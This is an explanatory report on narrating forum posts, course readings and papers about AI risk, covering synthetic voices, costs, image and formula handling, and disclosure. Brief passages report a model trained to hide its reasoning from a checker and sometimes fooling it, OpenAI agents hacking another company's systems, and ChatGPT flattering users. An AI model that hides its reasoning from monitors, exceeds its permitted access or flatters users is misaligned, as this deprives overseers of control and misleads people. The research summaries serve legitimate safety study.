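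This helps only when a description exists and is informative. The November 2026 notes on LessWrong's feed, which reproduce images from eight of the 11 posts, contain descriptions in two different styles. Under jenn's post about ugly street furniture, some are chatty captions about the mansions she had visited. Others read like "Red British telephone box beside modern glass phone booth." The uniform style of the second kind suggests that a vision model wrote them, but nothing in the notes confirms this.

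Many of these descriptions identify a chart but not what it shows. One mentions two line graphs of a model's accuracy over a number of rounds, for more and less capable models, but doesn't indicate which did better. In a post on slowing AI development by Thomas Larsen and a co-author, the descriptions of four of the 14 images give only the type of chart, such as "Treemap". By contrast, a listener doesn't need to see the graph to use an author's caption elsewhere on the feed, which states that posts in the top 5 per cent have become much less likely to be curated.

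Some descriptions stop partway through. Several end with "Bar graph titled" or "Line graph titled", and others with "tweets:" or "The tweet reads:", all places where a quotation mark would normally come next. In a web page's code, a quotation mark usually ends the alt text, so one inside a description would cut off the rest unless the software first converted it into a safe form. If this formatting error is the cause, the model may have written complete descriptions. The faulty text appears in the written notes, and the audio may not have the same problem.

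TYPE III AUDIO once considered putting screenshots of tables and graphs in episode descriptions. The images in LessWrong's episode notes serve much the same purpose, but Apple Podcasts and Spotify don't display them, so the notes recommend using another app.

The producer of DWATV, a podcast of Zvi Mowshowitz's posts, describes the images, transcribes their text, and uses several synthetic voices. The resulting script for Mowshowitz's hundredth post on AI was 128,000 characters long, and the episode lasted 2 hours and 17 minutes. Listeners lose less than they would with a placeholder, but they have to sit through a description of every image, while a reader can just glance at it.

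### Mathematics

A formula uses position to convey meaning, and ordinary text extraction often discards position. The LaTeX Project recorded how reading software handled a test document. The software read one formula as "that an plus b-en equals c-en", apparently because it did not recognise raised letters as powers. A small grid of numbers, with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 below, seems to have become "thirteen twenty four" because the software read down the columns and joined the digits. It also read a table as an ordinary paragraph and a page header as part of the text.

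If the page preserves the structure of a formula, the software can speak every part of it, but the result is hard to follow. Stony Brook University has published a transcript of a screen reader, a program that speaks on-screen text for blind people, reading an equation from quantum mechanics. Part of it goes "C subscript M left parenthesis T right parenthesis equals minus fraction". The phrase is accurate, but the listener has to reassemble the equation mentally while the voice moves on to the next symbol.

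In 2022 the EA Forum Team hoped for "much better handling of images, graphs and formulae" within months. The LessWrong announcement the following July promised to narrate formulas only "in some simple cases". Posts with a lot of mathematics came to carry a warning instead. A December 2024 episode on LessWrong's feed opens with a note that the article uses LaTeX notation 449 times, so the narration may be hard to follow, and that the episode description links to the original. Kat Woods of Nonlinear had suggested a similar disclaimer for posts full of numbers in 2021.

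Counting notation is a crude way to judge difficulty, because a single letter in a sentence can count as much as a long equation. An October 2025 episode on LessWrong's feed carries a warning that the post uses notation 102 times. Its author, Fabien Roger, had trained a small language model to solve math problems while making its written reasoning unintelligible to people. The model sometimes fooled the program checking it, but after Roger strengthened the checks, it never found reasoning that was both unintelligible and useful. Roger explains this in plain prose at the start, so a listener put off by the warning would miss a result that is easy to understand by ear.

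Another October 2025 episode on LessWrong's feed has raw LaTeX code in its list of headings, with backslashes and curly brackets where the symbols should be. According to the times beside the headings, the proof section takes 79 seconds to cover three results and two supporting lemmas, and the proof of the third result takes 11 seconds. Unless the written proofs are unusually short, the narration must leave out most of the working. A listener could learn what the author set out to prove, but would have to open the post to check the proof.

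### One passage read in three ways

An invented passage shows how these choices combine. Suppose a post about catching AI systems that misbehave contains these two sentences:

> If each check catches a share p of attacks, the share that gets past n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ.³ The chart shows how quickly this falls.

Footnote 3 reads: "This assumes that the checks fail independently. Checks with a shared blind spot let more through." The chart has four bars, which show the share of attacks that get past one, two, three and four checks when each check catches half of all attacks. The bars are at 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 per cent.

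| Reading | What the listener hears |
|---|---|
| Literal | "If each check catches a share p of attacks, the share that gets past n checks is one minus p n three. The chart shows how quickly this falls." The footnote follows at the end of the article, without any introduction. |
| Rule-based script | "If each check catches a share p of attacks, the share that gets past n checks is one minus p to the power of n. The chart shows how quickly this falls. There's an image here. Bar graph of attacks by number of checks." The episode notes mention one omitted footnote. |
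| Careful human | "If each check catches a share p of attacks, some still get past all n checks. To find that share, take one minus p and raise the whole of that to the power n. A footnote adds that this assumes the checks fail independently. Checks with a shared blind spot let more through. The chart takes the case where each check catches half the attacks. One check lets through 50 per cent, two let through 25, three about 12 and four about 6." |

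The literal reading loses the power and makes the footnote number part of the formula. The rule-based script is much better, but "one minus p to the power of n" has two meanings. With three checks that each catch half the attacks, the intended formula gives 12.5 per cent, but a listener who applies the power only to p will get 87.5 per cent. The chart would have revealed the mistake, but the script describes only the chart's type and subject. The script also leaves out the footnote, so the listener doesn't learn that the real figure may be higher.

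The human version avoids these problems, but it is nearly three times as long as the original. The narrator also has to understand the formula, decide that the footnote is important and read the chart correctly. Woods accepted that human narrators would still be useful for posts with a lot of mathematics or graphs, because they could describe this material aloud, as the narrator of Scott Alexander's blog did.

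### Empty and outdated episodes

Automatic production can also fail completely. A listener found Nonlinear Library episodes that lasted 22 seconds and contained only the standard introduction and ending. Woods said that Nonlinear was working on the problem but gave no cause. The software may have failed to extract the post's text and then voiced the rest of the template. A simple safeguard would be to hold back any episode whose script is much shorter than the post.

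Some episodes are still published with empty fields. In November 2026, a 47-minute episode by Starlight appeared on LessWrong's feed with nothing between the quotation marks where its title should have been. The web address in the notes shows that the post was about the retirement of AI models, but anyone scanning a list of episodes would see only the author's name.

A narration can become outdated when the post is edited. A listener to the LessWrong announcement heard that Perrin Walker would keep reading "selected" curated posts, but the word on the page was by then "most". TYPE III AUDIO was paying about $1 per hour of audio at the time, so it disagreed with the listener's assumption that making new audio after every edit would be too expensive. It planned to detect major changes automatically, which it thought would make the problem relatively easy to fix.

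Deciding what counts as a major change is harder than making the new recording. The change from "selected" to "most" alters the meaning, but a program that measures how much text has changed would miss this one-word edit and flag 20 spelling corrections that leave the meaning intact.

The player's design makes edits soon after publication especially likely to be missing from the narration. An edit normally leaves a post's address unchanged, so a search by address will keep finding the old recording unless another part of the system detects the change. The first visit to a page can trigger its narration, so the recording may come from the earliest version of the post. All 11 of LessWrong's November episodes came out within about two days of the post's publication.

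Human narrators can avoid some of this by waiting. In the comments on Nonlinear's launch post, David Reinstein explained that the narrator of Alexander's blog waited until the day after publication because Alexander often adjusted his posts.

When a page is edited, ElevenLabs' *How to Update an Audio Native Player* tells its owner to open the audio project, change the script, export a new file and publish it, then select the new version. This gives owners a chance to check the script, but they have to remember to update it. BeyondWords' *Audio articles* advertises that customers who update an article pay only for the new paragraphs. Updating by paragraph would suit forum posts well, because a small correction to a long post would require only a few seconds of new speech.

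Even a quick correction doesn't reach people who have already heard or downloaded the episode. LessWrong's notes give the date a post first appeared but not the date of the version that was recorded. Including both dates would let listeners check whether the author had edited the post since that version.

### Language models and fixed rules

A language model can describe what each new image shows, which a fixed label can't do. The programmer Simon Willison runs an automated account that posts a daily screenshot of charts of COVID levels in a Californian county's wastewater. For more than two years, the alt text only identified the image as a screenshot of the latest charts, which was accurate but not useful. In 2024 Willison had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a new description from each day's image. These descriptions can include what has changed, provided that the model reads the charts correctly.

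Paper2Audio, an app for listening to academic and professional documents, applies the same idea more widely. Its makers say it replaces tables, figures and mathematics with spoken summaries, and they claim high accuracy on documents that standard text-to-speech cannot handle. A summary may be more useful for deciding whether to read a paper than for following a proof.

Fixed rules are still better for tasks with one correct answer, such as removing web addresses or making sure that every closing list note has an opening one. These tasks don't need a language model, and a rule gives the same result each time. Models are more useful where the right choice depends on meaning, such as deciding whether a footnote limits the main claim, whether a block contains code or prose, or what a chart is meant to show. A current model could write something close to the human version of the passage about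 checks, cheaply enough to use on thousands of posts.

A model's mistakes would be harder to notice. Anyone who hears "two three R D S" knows that something has gone wrong. If a model misread the formula and wrote that three checks let through 87.5 per cent of attacks, the listener would have no reason to doubt it. Software could catch some of these errors by comparing the numbers in a script with those in the post, and refer the remaining doubtful cases to a person. That would bring back the manual review that TYPE III AUDIO planned in 2022, but only for the few passages in each post that need it.

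## Human readers and synthetic voices

The forums switched from human narrators to software in 2023, mainly to save money. By then the cost gap looked much wider than in 2021, when Nonlinear estimated $30 an episode for a human narrator and $1 for software.

### What an hour of narration costs

When the EA Forum gave up human readings in August 2023, TYPE III AUDIO put their cost at $500 per finished hour of audio. According to Backstage's *How Long Does It Take to Record an Audiobook?*, a voice actor should expect to spend about two hours in the studio for each finished hour. TYPE III AUDIO also had two proof-listeners. If one of them heard each recording once, an hour of audio took at least three hours of work, even when nobody found a mistake. The company paid staff other than its developers $30 to $50 an hour, so $500 would buy 10 to 17 hours of their time. Retakes, editing and management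 presumably account for much of the difference.

Human narration was also slow. TYPE III AUDIO produced 119 hours of it in its first year, less than a quarter of what it had planned. Its software, which it began using in June 2023, produced about 500 hours in four months.

Timing mattered to the EA Forum because most of the activity on a post comes in the first few days. In the comments on *Announcing EA Forum Podcast*, the project's representative said it was tricky to get a professional reading out that quickly. A user replied that few posts are urgent, that people can benefit from an episode without joining the discussion, and that volunteers would record some posts for free. The representative also argued that the forum could have software narrate every post for the price of a few human readings a week.

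TYPE III AUDIO's synthetic narrations used voices from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In July 2023 Azure charged $16 per million characters, while ElevenLabs, whose voices some listeners preferred, charged $180. TYPE III AUDIO estimated that a million characters is about 200,000 words, and that an hour of audio is about 9,000 words. A million characters therefore make about 22 hours of audio, so an hour cost about $0.72 with Azure and $8.10 with ElevenLabs.

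The company itself quoted $1 an hour for Azure and $10 for ElevenLabs, and these rounder figures are probably more accurate. Its conversion assumes five characters per word, including the space, which is low for this kind of writing. The 128,000-character script of Zvi Mowshowitz's hundredth AI post became an episode of 2 hours and 17 minutes, or about 56,000 characters an hour rather than the 45,000 the conversion implies. At that rate, Azure would have cost $0.90 an hour and ElevenLabs $10.09.

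Azure's price has hardly moved since. CostBench's *Microsoft Speech Services Pricing Calculator 2026* (2026) lists its neural voices at $15 per million characters. In November 2026 ElevenLabs was charging $80 per million for its newest model, v4, and half that for the faster v4 Turbo. ElevenLabs' *We've lowered API Agents pricing and introduced pay as you go* had announced a single round of cuts of up to 55 per cent to its text-to-speech prices. Google Cloud's *Text-to-Speech pricing* ranges from $4 per million characters for its old WaveNet voices to $160 for its Studio voices. Google charges for its recent Gemini voices by the length of the recording, at 25 audio tokens per second.

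The costs per hour below assume 60,000 characters an hour, which is ElevenLabs' own estimate. Only the Gemini figure doesn't depend on it.

| Voice | Listed price | One hour of audio |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, July 2023 | $16 per million characters | $0.96 |
| Azure neural, July 2026 | $15 per million characters | $0.90 |
| ElevenLabs, July 2023 | $180 per million characters | $10.80 |
| ElevenLabs v4, November 2026 | $80 per million characters | $4.80 |
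| ElevenLabs v4 Turbo, November 2026 | $40 per million characters | $2.40 |
| Google WaveNet, November 2026 | $4 per million characters | $0.24 |
| Google Chirp 3 HD, November 2026 | $30 per million characters | $1.80 |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash, November 2026 | $9 per million audio tokens | $0.81 |

Prices don't only fall. Google will double its charge for Gemini 3.8 Flash in January 2027, which will bring an hour to about $1.62.

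DAISY, which works on accessible publishing, compared the price of narrating a typical novel of 423,000 characters with mid-range voices from five services in *AI Text To Speech Cost Comparison* (2025). Azure and OpenAI would charge $6.35, Amazon and Google $6.77, and ElevenLabs $29.08. DAISY warned that correcting mispronounced passages throughout a book could double or triple the bill. Even tripled, the ElevenLabs price would be about $87, which is what the EA Forum would have paid for ten minutes of human narration.

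These figures cover only the speech. Building the software that prepares the scripts, makes the recordings and publishes them cost much more. In its first year, TYPE III AUDIO spent roughly $150,000 on developing and running its synthetic narration service. Spread over 500 hours of audio, that is $300 an hour, which is not very far below the price of human narration. At $1 an hour, the synthetic speech would have accounted for about $500 of the total.

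However, the company didn't have to rebuild the software for each post. It expected to spend another $10,000 to $30,000 over two years and to narrate more than 500 posts a month in that time for the EA Forum and LessWrong alone. That comes to less than $3 a post. Human narration doesn't get cheaper in this way, because a reader's hundredth hour takes about as much work as the first.

### LessWrong changes its reader

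Many of LessWrong's listeners already knew Perrin Walker from his readings of Scott Alexander's blog. One said that Walker's podcast was the only reason they got through long posts like Alexander's on "biological anchors", a method of forecasting AI progress.

In July 2023, LessWrong introduced synthetic narration. Walker would keep reading most curated posts, but the same podcast began to include synthetic readings of other popular posts. People who had subscribed to hear Walker also started getting the synthetic voice, without having changed their subscriptions.

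One subscriber, who dated the decline to 28 July, called the new voice too faulty to listen to and missed the effort Walker had put into describing images. They asked the site to reverse the change or move the synthetic episodes to another podcast. Another subscriber gave up partway through an episode about how fast AIs think and said they would rather read the article.

A third listener had followed LessWrong regularly, but only through the podcast. They skipped synthetic episodes because the unnatural emphasis made the essays confusing. They said every episode had been synthetic for months, and they logged in to ask what was going on. They accepted that a synthetic podcast was better than none, but said they would have to go back to reading.

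The complaint about emphasis isn't only a matter of taste, because stress often carries part of a sentence's meaning. In "The model didn't hide its reasoning from the monitor," stress on "hide" leads a listener to expect that the reasoning was in plain view but nobody understood it, while stress on "reasoning" suggests that the model hid something else. People reading the text choose the stress from context and can look back if it doesn't fit. If a synthetic voice stresses the wrong word, listeners have to notice the error and reinterpret the sentence while the next one is playing. Arguments about AI risk often depend on fine distinctions, so flat or misplaced stress may do more harm in them than in a news report.

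A member of LessWrong's team agreed that human and synthetic readings should be in separate podcasts, but defended the change. They said that the site had a tighter budget than before, and that having a human read every curated post was less obviously worth the cost. Synthetic narration was cheap and easy enough to use for many posts.

Other users cared most about having many posts to choose from. One user with poor and worsening eyesight did much of their reading by ear and wondered why they couldn't yet listen to everything on the internet. Another was pleased that a dyslexic friend might finally get to hear their writing. Walker could never have recorded every post. The synthetic voice made every new post available to people who need audio, though subscribers who wanted one or two essays a week for a commute lost something they valued.

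By February 2024 Walker's readings were back in the feed, with "[HUMAN VOICE]" at the start of each title and a request in the notes for listeners to support the readings on Patreon. Of 20 LessWrong episodes listed from 20 February to 12 April, 12 were read by Walker, one by an author and seven by software. Walker's 12 episodes total 4.3 hours, which would have cost more than $2,100 at the EA Forum's price and about $4 at TYPE III AUDIO's rate for synthetic speech.

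The label let people who disliked the synthetic voice skip it, but their apps still filled up with both kinds of episode. The label also shows how quickly expectations had changed, since in the summer of 2022 nobody needed to be told that a LessWrong episode had a human reader.

TYPE III AUDIO had planned to wind down its human narration service in the last quarter of 2024 and leave Walker to continue independently. Walker was already asking for Patreon support that February. In November 2026, episodes such as Dean Valentine's essay about Twitter appeared on LessWrong's curated feed without the label. The notes for other episodes on LessWrong's feed that month credit the narration to TYPE III AUDIO.

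### What listeners made of the voices

Opinions about synthetic narration had differed since the Nonlinear Library began. A commenter on Nonlinear's launch post recognized the library's first voice by ear as Matthew, from Amazon's speech service Polly. One person found it virtually indistinguishable from a human. Another thought it was good but lacked some of the prosody, the rhythm and melody of natural speech. A later commenter on the same post asked, "Am I alone in finding the text-to-speech voice really unpleasant?"

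When the EA Forum stopped paying for human readings, TYPE III AUDIO reported that its data suggested a "similar completion rate" for synthetic ones. This would be the best evidence that listeners don't mind synthetic voices, but the company published no figures with it. People had also been reading curated posts while software read everything, so the two sets of recordings differed in length and subject. A completion rate also leaves out anyone who avoids synthetic episodes entirely, like the LessWrong subscriber who skipped every one.

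The company admitted one weakness, that some posts benefit from a person's summary of their graphs, tables and images. It considered having people edit the scripts of curated posts and software read them aloud. This would remove most of the cost of human narration and still give listeners image descriptions like those one LessWrong subscriber had praised in Walker's readings.

In 2024 an EA Forum user complained that the forum's narrations had fallen behind the technology. The user had recently listened to an audiobook for about 15 minutes before a glitch revealed that the voice was synthetic. The project's representative replied that Azure was still the best choice considering cost, speed, reliability and control over details, but expected a better option later that year and promised to switch to it.

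That December the company asked listeners to help choose a new voice. In *EA Forum audio*, Hartree (posting as peterhartree, 2024) offered samples of three voices and collected votes for six days. A matching post went up on LessWrong. The team had picked the three after reviewing at least ten speech services and thought they were about equally good at emphasis and at avoiding errors, so the vote was about which voice people liked.

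The vote produced no clear winner. Ryan, the existing voice, tied for first place with a new voice called Echo, and their lead over the others was not statistically significant. In February 2025 Hartree announced that Ryan would stay for now, partly because regular listeners were used to it and would have to adjust to a replacement. Hartree also cited some evidence that expressive voices are harder to understand at high speed, and Ryan was the least expressive of the four. Ozzie Gooen, a forum user, had said during the vote that ease of listening at twice normal speed or more was probably the main thing they cared about.

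The vote was a poor test of whether listeners wanted something better than Ryan. Hartree did not publish the number of votes. People who still used the narrations were the most likely to vote, and anyone who had left because of the voice was unlikely to see the poll. Listening to the samples and filling in the form also took only one to ten minutes. A LessWrong user said in 2023 that their enjoyment of synthetic speech depended on how grating the voice became after a long time, which a short sample can't reveal.

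Hartree's experience with human narrators suggests that no voice would have pleased everyone. He found that, above a basic standard, the same narrators drew "love letters" and "hate mail" in surprisingly similar proportions. A feed with one voice for every post will therefore put some people off. A choice of voices would help, and it has become affordable for a small feed. The 29 LessWrong posts that reached 125 karma in December 2025 take six and a half hours to read. If they take twice as long to hear, ElevenLabs' v4 could voice them all for about $62, and Azure could provide a second version for $12. A human narrator at $500 per hour of audio would cost $6,500.

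Hartree said that when better models came out he would hold another survey, or switch without one. ElevenLabs and Google have both released new models since then. The credits on LessWrong's 2026 episodes list TYPE III AUDIO but not the voice or the company that supplies it, so listeners can tell whether the voice is Ryan only by its sound.

### Walker's forecast

In the 2024 list of his recordings, Walker predicted that human narration would be "essentially redundant within 1-2 years", except when celebrities narrate or authors read their own work. He thought this was probably a good thing. He had helped build the synthetic feeds, and said the EA Forum's podcast seemed to be doing perfectly well without him.

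The list shows how much this field had depended on one person. Besides his work for LessWrong, Alexander's blog and Radio Bostrom, it includes many pages of 80,000 Hours' website and its updated career guide, most of the core readings for two AI safety courses, essays for the forecasting site Metaculus and Joe Carlsmith's report on the danger of power-seeking AI systems. He had done little to promote the recordings because he found self-promotion embarrassing, and for some time he had tried to keep his real name off them. People who loved one series often didn't know about the others, so he made a single feed for all of them.

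The forecast has largely come true for organisations that pay to have their writing narrated. In August 2026, TYPE III AUDIO's front page offered publishers its automatic player and did not mention human readers.

Human readings could become redundant because listeners no longer notice a difference, or they could disappear because few publishers will pay 500 times as much for one. The evidence from the forums mostly supports the second explanation. The EA Forum and LessWrong both turned to software in 2023, when listeners could easily tell synthetic voices from human ones and some objected. Walker made his prediction after those decisions, so for the forums he was partly describing something that had already happened. The people who left had complained about the Azure voices of 2023, so it is unclear whether a good 2026 voice would satisfy them.

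### Authors who read their own work

Walker made an exception for authors because their recordings are very popular. David Reinstein, who had helped start the first EA Forum podcast, thought such recordings were often especially valuable because an author's tone shows what a passage is meant to convey. An author knows which word in a sentence to stress and whether a remark is a joke.

Carlsmith, for example, recorded his essay *On green* for his own podcast. LessWrong then released the same recording, with his permission, in a curated feed whose other episodes were read by Walker or the software. The episode lasts an hour and a quarter, so at Backstage's rate it would have taken about two and a half hours in a studio. LessWrong paid nothing for it, but it appeared 22 days after the essay, while four of the seven synthetic episodes in the same listing appeared within a day of the original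 post. The month before, Walker had read *Deep atheism and AI risk*, from the same series about how people should relate to minds unlike their own, so subscribers could compare the two readers on similar material.

When a commenter suggested including recordings by Carlsmith and Holden Karnofsky in the EA Forum's podcast, the project's representative was keen on the idea only for authors who had a talent for reading aloud and no better use for their time. The representative slightly worried that some authors would enjoy recording too much to notice that they had better things to do. For a researcher, two or three hours of recording may well be worth less than the same time spent on the next paper. But this depends on how many people listen, which few authors can know in advance.

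Not every author is the best reader of their own work. One writer had already recorded a set of sermons but asked Walker to record them again, because the writer had poor equipment and a faint German accent. TYPE III AUDIO published advice on how to make a good recording, and the EA Forum offered to replace the synthetic narration of a post with the author's own reading. This offer requires little from the forum, and listeners can use the synthetic version until the author's is ready.

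### A cast of synthetic voices

A producer known as Askwho makes DWATV, the podcast of Mowshowitz's posts, with voices from ElevenLabs. Mowshowitz quotes many people, and Askwho gives each of them a separate voice for the whole episode, so listeners can tell who is speaking without being told.

This takes a fair amount of editing by hand. For a post on OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, Askwho picked out the sample requests, the answers that followed the rules and the answers that broke them, gave each group its own voice and put them in a logical order. For a post about ChatGPT's flattery of its users, Askwho transcribed screenshots of conversations and gave each side a different voice. Other episodes include the emails between OpenAI's founders released in Elon Musk's lawsuit, and *the void*, a long essay on language models by the blogger nostalgebraist. Askwho also made a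 version of an interview that had probably already been released as audio, explaining that they take in information better by ear.

Voices also add an interpretation that isn't in the text. In an episode on Nate Silver's book about gamblers, Askwho gave Silver a voice originally made for contract-trading devils in a work of online fiction. Listeners who didn't know this may still have found the voice sly. When someone disliked the main voice, used for Mowshowitz, Askwho defended its "World Weary and Wise" quality, which suited passages where other people were making fairly ridiculous claims. That tone slants the narration in Mowshowitz's favor before he has replied. A human narrator does this too, but listeners who hear a whole cast may forget that one person chose every voice.

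Askwho called ElevenLabs the best service for narration in 2025 but "shockingly expensive", and asked listeners to subscribe to help with the cost. Voicing the script of Mowshowitz's hundredth AI post would have cost $23 at ElevenLabs' 2023 price. It would cost about $10 at the November 2026 price for v4, and about $2 with an Azure voice. These sums are small for one episode, but Mowshowitz publishes almost every day, often at great length. Askwho had no client or grant to cover the cost, and anyone could already hear the posts free in a plainer voice.

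### Telling listeners that a voice is synthetic

Nonlinear opened every ordinary episode of the Nonlinear Library by welcoming listeners and explaining that it used "Text-to-Speech software" to convert the writing into audio. Regular listeners probably tired of this introduction, but it made clear that the voice was synthetic.

LessWrong's feed is less direct. Its usual credit, "Narrated by TYPE III AUDIO", names a company and could also refer to a person reading on its behalf. In 2023 the company was producing both human and synthetic narration, so subscribers could not tell from the credit which they were getting. In 2024 they could tell from the "[HUMAN VOICE]" label, since any episode without it was synthetic. An October 2026 episode of Zvi's feed has the same credit, and the words "ai_narration" appear only in the tracking code at the end of a link, which few listeners will read. The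 omission matters more now than in 2023, when most people could hear that the voice was synthetic.

The European Union's AI Act regulates synthetic audio but requires little of a podcast like this. Article 50 requires companies that provide systems for generating audio to mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect. A mark that only software can detect doesn't tell listeners that the voice is synthetic. The duty falls mainly on the company that supplies the voice, such as Microsoft or ElevenLabs, and possibly on TYPE III AUDIO if its own system counts as a separate product. Software is exempt if it doesn't substantially change its user's input or the meaning of that input, and a maker of narration software might argue that reading a text aloud changes neither.

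People and organisations that use such systems must disclose the fact themselves if the result is a deepfake, which the Act defines as content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A stock voice reading a post by a named author probably doesn't qualify, because listeners are unlikely to think they are hearing the author. A copy of Carlsmith's voice reading an essay he never recorded probably would. Askwho's casts fall between these cases because they give real people's words to invented voices. The answer would depend on how closely a voice resembled the person and whether listeners knew it was synthetic. Askwho describes the episodes as AI podcasts and names ElevenLabs when announcing them, which is a fuller disclosure than the credit on LessWrong's feed.

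## Course readings, research papers and reports in audio

Readers' votes largely decide which forum posts the software narrates. Course organisers, institutes and individual authors choose texts themselves, sometimes years after publication, then find a narrator and usually pay for the recording. The arguments over consent mostly don't apply to these recordings, because the client is often the author. Course readings are an exception, because most of the texts belong to people other than the organiser.

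### AI Safety Fundamentals

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit in London, has run free online courses on the dangers of advanced AI since 2022. It says it has trained more than 5,000 professionals or, according to its *Technical AI Safety* page, more than 10,000 people. In 2023 its two main courses shared the name AI Safety Fundamentals. The alignment course introduced the alignment problem and the main research on it. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, wrote and updated its reading list. The governance course covered ways governments could address extreme risks from AI, such as standards, regulation and foreign policy.

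On 9 June 2023, TYPE III AUDIO and BlueDot announced recordings of most of the core readings for both courses and a few from a more advanced course, Alignment 201. Perrin Walker read them, and each course had its own feed.

The alignment readings varied widely in difficulty. Ngo's *Careers in Alignment* is a guide to resources for people considering joining the field. My Podcast Data, which reposts show notes, also lists a paper on superposition, in which a small neural network can represent more features than it has dimensions. Another recording, just over an hour long, is Scott Alexander's account of a dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher Paul Christiano about how suddenly AI will take off.

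The governance readings were often official documents. According to the podcast directory Chartable, BlueDot's additions in May 2024 included a summary of UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which has four values, ten principles and eleven policies. Somebody preparing for a policy job may need to know its contents, because 193 countries agreed to it.

Participants have to finish the week's readings and exercises before their group's live discussion. With the recordings, they can cover the readings on a commute and save their desk time for the exercises. One listener who welcomed the 2023 recordings could follow audio for eight hours a day or more but lost concentration after less than an hour of reading, and hadn't found a text-to-speech app good enough for the backlog. The recordings are public, so people who never enrol can use them too, as can independent groups. *Running Versions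 of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* (Landes, 2026) explains that these groups may run the courses largely without asking permission.

The 2023 announcement doesn't mention permission from the writers of the readings. The episode notes generally link to the original text and often name its author. BlueDot has since written some of its own readings, which it can narrate without outside permission and tailor to the course.

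### A feed that fell behind its courses

By February 2026 BlueDot was running four courses, which Landes lists as AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety, Frontier AI Governance and Biosecurity. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. BlueDot had also moved the AI Safety Fundamentals websites onto its own platform, according to a notice preserved by Longterm Wiki. The podcast is now called *BlueDot Narrated*, though TYPE III AUDIO's front page still used the old name in August.

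For a while, BlueDot added readings from the new courses to the feed. According to Podcast Details, in September 2025 it added a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which argues that a government-led project to build superintelligence is inevitable. It also added an introduction by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse to AI control, research on preventing misaligned systems from doing harm.

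BlueDot Impact's *BlueDot Narrated*, which has 215 episodes, later shifted to biosecurity. Of the newest 23 episodes, 22 are about pandemics, dangerous experiments or biological engineering, and five of those discuss how AI might add to the danger. The other is *What is AI Alignment?*, written by BlueDot itself.

At the end of August 2026, the feed's newest episodes were still from mid-January. By then, the first unit of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* had gained a reading or exercise on how to respond to the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company's systems. The incident was in the news in August, so the January recordings are too old to cover it.

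The main obstacle is probably that somebody has to notice that the reading list has changed and order the recording, rather than cost, since synthetic speech is cheap. Participants also have to find the right episode. The courses now share a feed, and podcast apps usually put the newest episodes first, so anyone taking AGI Strategy must search for each title or scroll past a couple of dozen episodes about pathogens. Superseded readings stay in the feed, so someone who plays it from the beginning will hear something close to the 2023 syllabus.

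### Nick Bostrom's papers

Peter Hartree's team, which produced Radio Bostrom, chose what to narrate. The team had Nick Bostrom's permission but no formal connection with him. A grant from the FTX Future Fund, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange, supported the work.

The first 27 episodes in the Radio Bostrom feed are dated one a day from 1 to 27 August 2022 and total almost 27 hours. The shortest is a 12-minute primer on the doomsday argument, an attempt to show from simple premises that people underestimate the risk of extinction. The longest is a three-hour list of questions and answers about transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. One episode is a French translation, and another is a magazine article that the audio service Curio had already recorded.

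TYPE III AUDIO says the industry standard is three to six hours of narration and editing per finished hour. At that rate, the team's own recordings would have taken roughly 80 to 160 hours. A year later, the EA Forum paid $500 per finished hour for human narration, and at that price the recordings would have cost about $13,000.

Only three of the 27 are mainly about AI. Bostrom wrote one with Yudkowsky, on the ethics of AI, and two with Carl Shulman, on how people should treat digital minds. Most of the others are about human enhancement, ethics or existential risk (threats to humanity's whole future). In *An Audio Introduction to Nick Bostrom*, Hartree (posting as peterhartree, 2022) announced a selection for newcomers at the end of August 2022.

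The series more or less ended there. In 2024 the feed gained two items, a 97-second notice of Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* and an 81-second synthetic-voice episode on his paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. The episode is long enough to cover the abstract but not the paper. Its description has "A-eye" where Bostrom wrote "AI", apparently because someone had respelled the word to help the voice pronounce it.

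### Joe Carlsmith's report

Joe Carlsmith commissioned a recording of his report on power-seeking AI, which examines how likely AI systems are to gain power over people against their wishes, with permanent and disastrous results. Walker's reading lasts more than three hours.

The length matters because each step of the argument depends on the earlier ones. Carlsmith sets out six premises, assigns a probability to each and combines them. The chapters called Timelines, Incentives, Alignment, Deployment, Correction and Catastrophe cover these steps, and the estimates come near the end. According to TYPE III AUDIO's notes for the episode, his overall figure was about 5 per cent by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10 per cent.

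A chain like this can produce a low probability from premises that each seem fairly likely. If someone gave each of six premises a 60 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, the result would be just under 5 per cent. Listeners who stop following during one chapter can't judge whether the result is reasonable, and those who hear only the result don't know which premise to dispute.

One commenter on Carlsmith's announcement of the recording, *[Linkpost] Human-narrated audio version of “Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?”*, called the report a favourite but had never managed to read it all because they have severe difficulty with visual information. Until the recording, they had picked up its content second-hand from podcasts.

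Carlsmith later cut the report to less than half its length for a book from Oxford University Press, and released a human narration of the shorter version too.

### Citations, figures and technical terms

Narrating academic texts involves decisions that seldom arise with blog posts. Reference lists are the easy part. They take nine seconds in the recording of Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* and seven in that of another paper, which is long enough to mention the references but not to read them out.

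Citations inside sentences are harder to handle. A narrator can leave out a bracketed name and date without damaging the sentence, but in "Smith's objection fails" the name is part of the argument. If the narrator omits every bracketed citation, listeners lose track of the evidence, as they do when links are left out of forum posts. This matters a good deal in a report like Carlsmith's, where many of the probabilities are admittedly subjective.

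Radio Bostrom's readers set aside time for figures and tables. *The Reversal Test*, a paper by Bostrom and Toby Ord on people's bias towards the status quo, has two figures, and each has its own chapter in the recording. The first of these runs for 99 seconds, long enough for a full description. A table of information hazards, which are ways that spreading true information can do harm, gets two and a quarter minutes. The table is mostly words, so it suits reading aloud better than a table of measurements would. In the chapter list for a paper on embryo selection, the label "(Text Resumes)" appears three times to mark where the main argument continues after an interruption.

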